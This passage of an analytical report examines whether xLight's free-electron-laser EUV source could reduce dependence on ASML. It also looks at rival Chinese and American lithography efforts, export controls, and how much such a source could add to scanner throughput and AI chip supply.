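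If ASML's scanners did use xLight's light source, the United States and the Netherlands would depend on each other. The Netherlands could respond to an American refusal by withholding scanners, parts or service from American fabs. This would hurt ASML badly, so the threat is not very credible in an ordinary trade dispute. But it would also hurt Intel's and TSMC's American fabs, and Washington would have to consider that before using its veto. Some officials might welcome this mutual dependence because each side would have a reason to keep supplying the other, though the United States would still depend on ASML.

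Finally, allies can avoid a new American veto by not buying the American FEL. The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests how governments would react to such a veto. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea could keep LPP as a second option even if it cost somewhat more, and ASML would gladly keep improving it. Buyers will have more reason to avoid depending on an FEL if Washington treats it more openly as a means of control.

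### Replacing the whole tool

Substrate, a San Francisco startup, is developing a lithography tool that would reduce dependence on ASML more directly. In October 2025 it announced $100 million of funding for the complete tool, which uses X-rays from a particle accelerator, and it wants to make chips with it in its own American fabs. If the tool worked, a fab could print its finest layers without an ASML scanner, and the Dutch government would have no control over the machine.

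Substrate therefore has far more to build than xLight. It needs optics, masks and resists suited to X-rays, and stages that align successive layers precisely at production speed. xLight avoids most of this work by relying on ASML and Zeiss. Canon also tried X-ray lithography and abandoned it.

A third American company, Tau Systems, is closer to xLight's approach. It wants to use laser pulses to accelerate electrons over a few millimetres and fit the whole source into a shipping container, according to *Another contender emerges to challenge ASML’s EUV source tech* (van Gerven, 2026). Giving each scanner its own small source would avoid xLight's problem of one failure stopping many machines, but Tau's source would still need another company's scanner.

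### China's own EUV work

China has had to develop its own machines since the Dutch blocked sales. In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a company with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed an LPP source producing more than 15 watts. About 90% of its components were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts commercial use three to five years away, between 2029 and 2031.

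The source produces 15 watts, one-fortieth as much as ASML's most powerful commercial model. The scanner in the earlier example, which exposes a wafer in 22 seconds at 200 watts, would take almost five minutes at 15 watts, and its throughput would fall from 100 wafers an hour to about 12. That is too slow for a competitive fab but enough for research. ASML needed eight years to get from one watt to volume production. China could move faster because it knows which approach works, though it has to do without ASML's suppliers.

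News reports in December 2025 described a separate project in Shenzhen that had built a prototype EUV machine, not just a light source, with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

Chinese physicists are also working on accelerators, and Tsinghua researchers have proposed using a storage ring, in which electrons circulate for a long time, as an EUV source. A laser would keep the electrons in microbunches so that they could emit strong light on every lap, rather than only once as they do in an FEL. The designs aim for about a kilowatt of EUV light. In 2021 a team from Tsinghua and two German institutes demonstrated the basic mechanism at a ring in Berlin. The microbunches survived a full lap, but the experiment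 used a laser at 1,064 nanometres and made no EUV light. China also runs research FELs in Dalian and Shanghai, so American controls cannot keep it from learning how such machines work.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales only pushes Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. China's efforts since 2019 support his view that the limits give them an incentive to do so, but it doesn't follow that China would have stopped trying if it could buy from ASML. Meanwhile, Chinese fabs have had to work without EUV.

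### Would American FEL technology help China?

An FEL source shipped from the United States would fall under US export law wherever it went. American controls on chipmaking equipment cover specially designed components as well as complete machines, so a source built for EUV scanners would probably need a licence for China, and Washington would almost certainly refuse one. The March draft of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would go further. It includes the principle that toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from American or allied components, and it names SMEE, China's main lithography company, among the firms it would cut off.

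Knowledge is harder to control. A company can need a licence to share unpublished designs and software with a foreign engineer, even inside the United States, but published research generally does not require one. xLight's engineers have already described their concept in public, and accelerator physicists have exchanged ideas across borders for decades. The more valuable secrets would come from operating the Albany prototype, such as how to keep the beam steady for months and how to stop the first mirrors from degrading.

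If China obtained those secrets, or built a comparable source itself, it would still lack a scanner. A stronger source cannot make up for mirrors that blur the pattern or stages that misplace it. A good source would help Chinese researchers test mirrors and resists, and it would remove a serious obstacle if the Shenzhen machine or a successor had adequate optics. A state programme might accept an accelerator's size and cost more readily than a commercial chipmaker would. But until China has those optics, American controls on light sources would restrict a part that it cannot use for production.

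## What more EUV light could do for American fabs and the supply of AI chips

ASML cannot build scanners as fast as chipmakers want them. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. A light source that let each scanner process more wafers could therefore increase the supply of AI chips, even if it did not weaken ASML's monopoly. How much depends on how fast scanners can run and on whether memory, packaging and the rest of the fab can keep up. American fabs would also have to install the new source while scanners are still scarce.

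### The scanner shortage

In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV scanners at about 65 for the year. It planned to add 30% for 2027, for a total of about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. By October it wanted to add more than that, and some customers were asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

Zeiss, whose capacity limits ASML's output, is expanding slowly. James reported in July 2026 that Zeiss had just opened the first building of its expansion, four years after breaking ground. Skilled people are also hard to add quickly. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, guessed that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people doing its work for ASML. He expected EUV scanners to become the main limit on AI computing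 in 2028 or 2029.

Each new scanner needs its own set of mirrors, but with a brighter source, scanners can process more wafers using mirrors that Zeiss has already made. Chipmakers are already paying for this kind of gain. ASML (2026) explained that its service and upgrade revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was €300 million higher than it had expected because customers wanted more output from the machines they owned.

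ASML's 1,000-watt source would get around the optics shortage in the same way, and probably sooner. Zeiss also has time to expand. If it started another building now and took four years again, the building would open around the end of 2030, before an FEL is likely to be in production.

### How many more wafers

A simple model gives a rough idea of the gain. Suppose that each wafer exposure takes a fixed overhead plus an exposure time that shrinks as source power rises:

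time per wafer = overhead + k / power

ASML's machines now process 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16.4 seconds. ASML's target for the end of the decade is 330 an hour, or one every 10.9 seconds. If the current rate assumes a 600-watt source and the target a 1,000-watt source, then k, the source energy needed to expose one wafer, is about 8,180 watt-seconds, and the overhead that doesn't depend on source power is 2.7 seconds per wafer.

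| Source power | Exposure | Overhead | Wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 13.6 s | 2.7 s | 220 |
| 1,000 W | 8.2 s | 2.7 s | 330 |
| 2,000 W | 4.1 s | 2.7 s | about 530 |

This illustration assumes that the dose stays the same, that the stages can move as fast as the light allows, and that ASML's whole gain from 220 to 330 wafers an hour comes from power. The last assumption is doubtful because 2.7 seconds is very little overhead for stepping between about 80 fields, so ASML is probably counting on faster stages as well. The 600-watt figure may also be wrong, because van Gerven links that source to High NA scanners. If standard scanners reach 220 wafers an hour with 500 watts, the overhead doubles to 5.5 seconds and a 2,000-watt source gives only 440 wafers an hour.

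Scanner speed would limit the gain from more light in any case. Van Gerven reports that ASML's scanners should eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour. At those speeds, xLight's source would beat ASML's 330 wafers an hour by about 20 to 50%. Across the 16 scanners that xLight hopes to run from one accelerator, that would equal 3 to 8 extra machines. By comparison, ASML plans to raise its yearly output by about 20 machines between 2026 and 2027 alone.

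Patel puts the price of an EUV scanner at $300 million to $400 million, so those few machines would still be worth between $1 billion and $3.3 billion. That is roughly what a chipmaker might pay for the FEL's extra output, though one that could not get more scanners at any price might pay more.

Higher doses would strengthen the case for xLight. If the dose doubled, the same model would give about 190 wafers an hour at 1,000 watts and 330 at 2,000, a gain of 75%. But if ASML's own source had reached 1,500 watts by then, scanners using it would process about 264 wafers an hour, and xLight's lead would shrink to 25%.

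### From wafers to finished AI chips

Patel also estimated how many scanners AI computing needs. Filling one gigawatt of data centres with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes.

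Patel assumes that a scanner completes 75 passes an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. At that rate, producing a gigawatt's worth of chips each year takes about three and a half scanners. Patel does not explain why 75 passes an hour is so far below ASML's figure of 220, though higher doses in real production may account for part of the gap. The estimate also leaves out future gains in throughput, so it probably overstates how many scanners AI will need by 2030.

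By this measure, 3 to 8 extra scanners would provide chips for roughly 1 to 2 gigawatts of data centres a year. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Enverus, an energy analytics firm, forecasts that the world will produce 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, which looks low next to Patel's figure. Even on that forecast, one FEL would add less than a tenth to world production.

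It would add that much only if scanners were the limit, and so far packaging and memory have run short first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage in late 2024 and early 2025 of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expected it to remain so through 2027. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. They could get more logic chips by outbidding phone and computer makers.

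That option is running out. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that AI would take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026. TSMC could not quickly make more because it had too little cleanroom space and would need about two years to catch up.

More light would help a crowded fab because a faster scanner takes up no extra floor space. But a 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, only 20 of which use EUV, and between lithography steps other machines deposit, etch and clean. To turn 30% more EUV throughput into 30% more wafers, TSMC would need the same increase from all of these other machines, and adding machines takes up floor space.

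Making more logic wafers would not increase the supply of memory either. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four. Patel adds 0.9 million EUV passes per gigawatt to those for 3-nanometre logic, and most of these are for memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, so an FEL at an American logic fab would not speed up those passes. If the fab used the extra light to raise its yield instead of processing more wafers, each additional working chip would still need memory and packaging.

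Enverus calls packaging the main near-term bottleneck, but Chiam and colleagues and Epoch AI both found that the bottleneck was easing, and their more detailed data make them more convincing. Patel considers a shortage of electricity easier to solve than a shortage of chips, since companies can build a data centre in less than a year but need two or three years to build a fab.

Today's shortages are a poor guide to the 2030s, because memory makers and TSMC have time to build several more fabs by then. Each new fab would need scanners, so ASML and Zeiss could become the bottleneck that Patel predicts. xLight's contribution to AI depends on that bottleneck forming and lasting until FELs are ready.

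### Intel, TSMC and Terafab

Cailian Press, a Chinese news agency cited by TrendForce, considers FELs too large for conventional fabs. A chipmaker could put the accelerator beside an existing building, but it would still have to route the beam beneath a running cleanroom and take scanners out of service to refit them. On a new site, it could plan for all this from the start.

**Intel** has the most experience with High NA, where xLight's polarised light would help most. In September 2026, ASML (2026) and Intel said that Intel was using High NA in volume production for selected layers of some Panther Lake PC processors. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported in July that Intel can print the same layers on standard EUV scanners in Oregon with matching yields. Intel can therefore still make these chips without High NA.

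High NA should matter more for 14A, the process that follows Intel's current 18A. In its 2025 roadmap, Intel planned to start trial production in 2027. A High NA scanner exposes only half the usual field at a time, but the largest AI chips fill nearly all of a usual field, so designers must split them into smaller chips or stitch two exposures together. Half-size fields also require more stops per wafer, so extra light saves a smaller share of the time. Intel and ASML are working on masks twice as large, which would ease both problems.

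Intel's Oregon fab is already running, so an FEL there would be a retrofit. Intel has more freedom in Ohio, where in 2025 it postponed the opening of the site's first fab to 2030 or 2031. That leaves time to reserve space for an accelerator, but probably not to have one working when the fab opens.

TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, and its Arizona site has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. As of January 2026, TSMC planned volume production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027. It was building a third, for 2-nanometre and later processes, and seeking permits for a fourth. Semiconductor Engineering listed the Arizona fabs among the projects that needed more EUV capacity.

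TSMC said in 2022 that the first two fabs would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year. At 20 EUV passes per wafer and Patel's rate per scanner, that would take about 20 scanners, so a single FEL could light most of them. But TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and then transfers them to Arizona, so it is unlikely to try a new light source in Arizona first. xLight is still trying to bring TSMC into its project (Liang and Li, 2026, *Pat Gelsinger joins xLight in bid to bring TSMC into US-made*).

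In theory, **Terafab** is the best fit. Musk announced it in March 2026 as a Texas complex for logic, memory and packaging, and Intel joined in April to contribute its 14A process. SpaceX has filed plans for a $55 billion site in Grimes County that could grow to $119 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject*. Fouquet has discussed the project directly with Musk.

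The evidence that Terafab will use an FEL is thin. In August Musk announced a first investment of $16.8 billion and showed a concept video of the complex, which is planned at 100 million square feet. When someone asked online whether a large ring in the middle was a particle accelerator, Musk replied "FEL FTW" (for the win), according to 财联社's *马斯克的新挑战* (2026). He endorsed the idea but didn't mention xLight.

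Musk has an unusually strong reason to want each scanner to produce more. He wants Terafab to produce a terawatt of computing a year, which by Patel's measure would take 3,500 scanners. Even at the 110 a year planned for 2028, ASML would need more than 30 years to build them. A 50% gain in throughput would reduce the number needed by over a thousand, but the target would still be far out of reach.

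Terafab will probably start with ASML's own source. Its first EUV scanner is due in mid-2027 and could sit idle while builders finish an experimental facility, according to *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* in Tom's Hardware. An FEL could come only in a later phase. None of the three companies appears to have committed to buying from xLight.

### When it could matter

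AI computing is growing much faster than an FEL could speed up scanners. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, a 20 to 50% gain on every EUV scanner in the world would equal two to five months of growth.

The gain would matter more if scanners became the bottleneck and growth slowed. Patel's count of 250 to 300 installed scanners and ASML's plans imply that the world's fleet will grow about 25% a year in 2027 and 2028. At that rate, a 20 to 50% gain equals 10 to 22 months of new scanners.

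Some forecasters expect the most important changes in AI to come before any FEL. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, the AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. xLight's prototype is due in 2028. If these forecasters are right, developers will train those systems on chips printed with ASML's source, and xLight could affect only how many copies run afterwards. Such AI might speed up the design of particle accelerators, but it would help ASML's engineers too, and xLight would still have to build a vault and run the beam for months to prove it reliable.

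To add to the chip supply before 2030, xLight would need its Albany system to work on schedule in 2028, a chipmaker to start using a production system in 2029, and ASML to help throughout. Even then, one system would add only the equivalent of 3 to 8 scanners. xLight might have more effect by giving ASML a reason to improve its own source faster.

How much capacity xLight could add in the early 2030s depends on ASML's progress and on decisions that chipmakers must make soon. A fab opening with an FEL in 2033 needs a design by about 2030, when its owner will have seen at most two years of results from Albany. The FEL would add capacity only if ASML's own sources stayed near 1,000 watts, or if doses rose faster than ASML could add power. Under those conditions, if all three production systems on xLight's roadmap were feeding 16 scanners each, they would add the equivalent of 10 to 25 scanners.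 Patel expects about 700 EUV scanners in use by 2030, so this would raise capacity by 1.5 to 3.5%.

The effect could be larger later in the decade if scanners are still scarce and FELs have proved dependable. Supplying 700 scanners would take 44 accelerators. Hosler suggests a minimum pace of five accelerators a year if the industry adopts FELs. At that pace, building all 44 would take about nine years.
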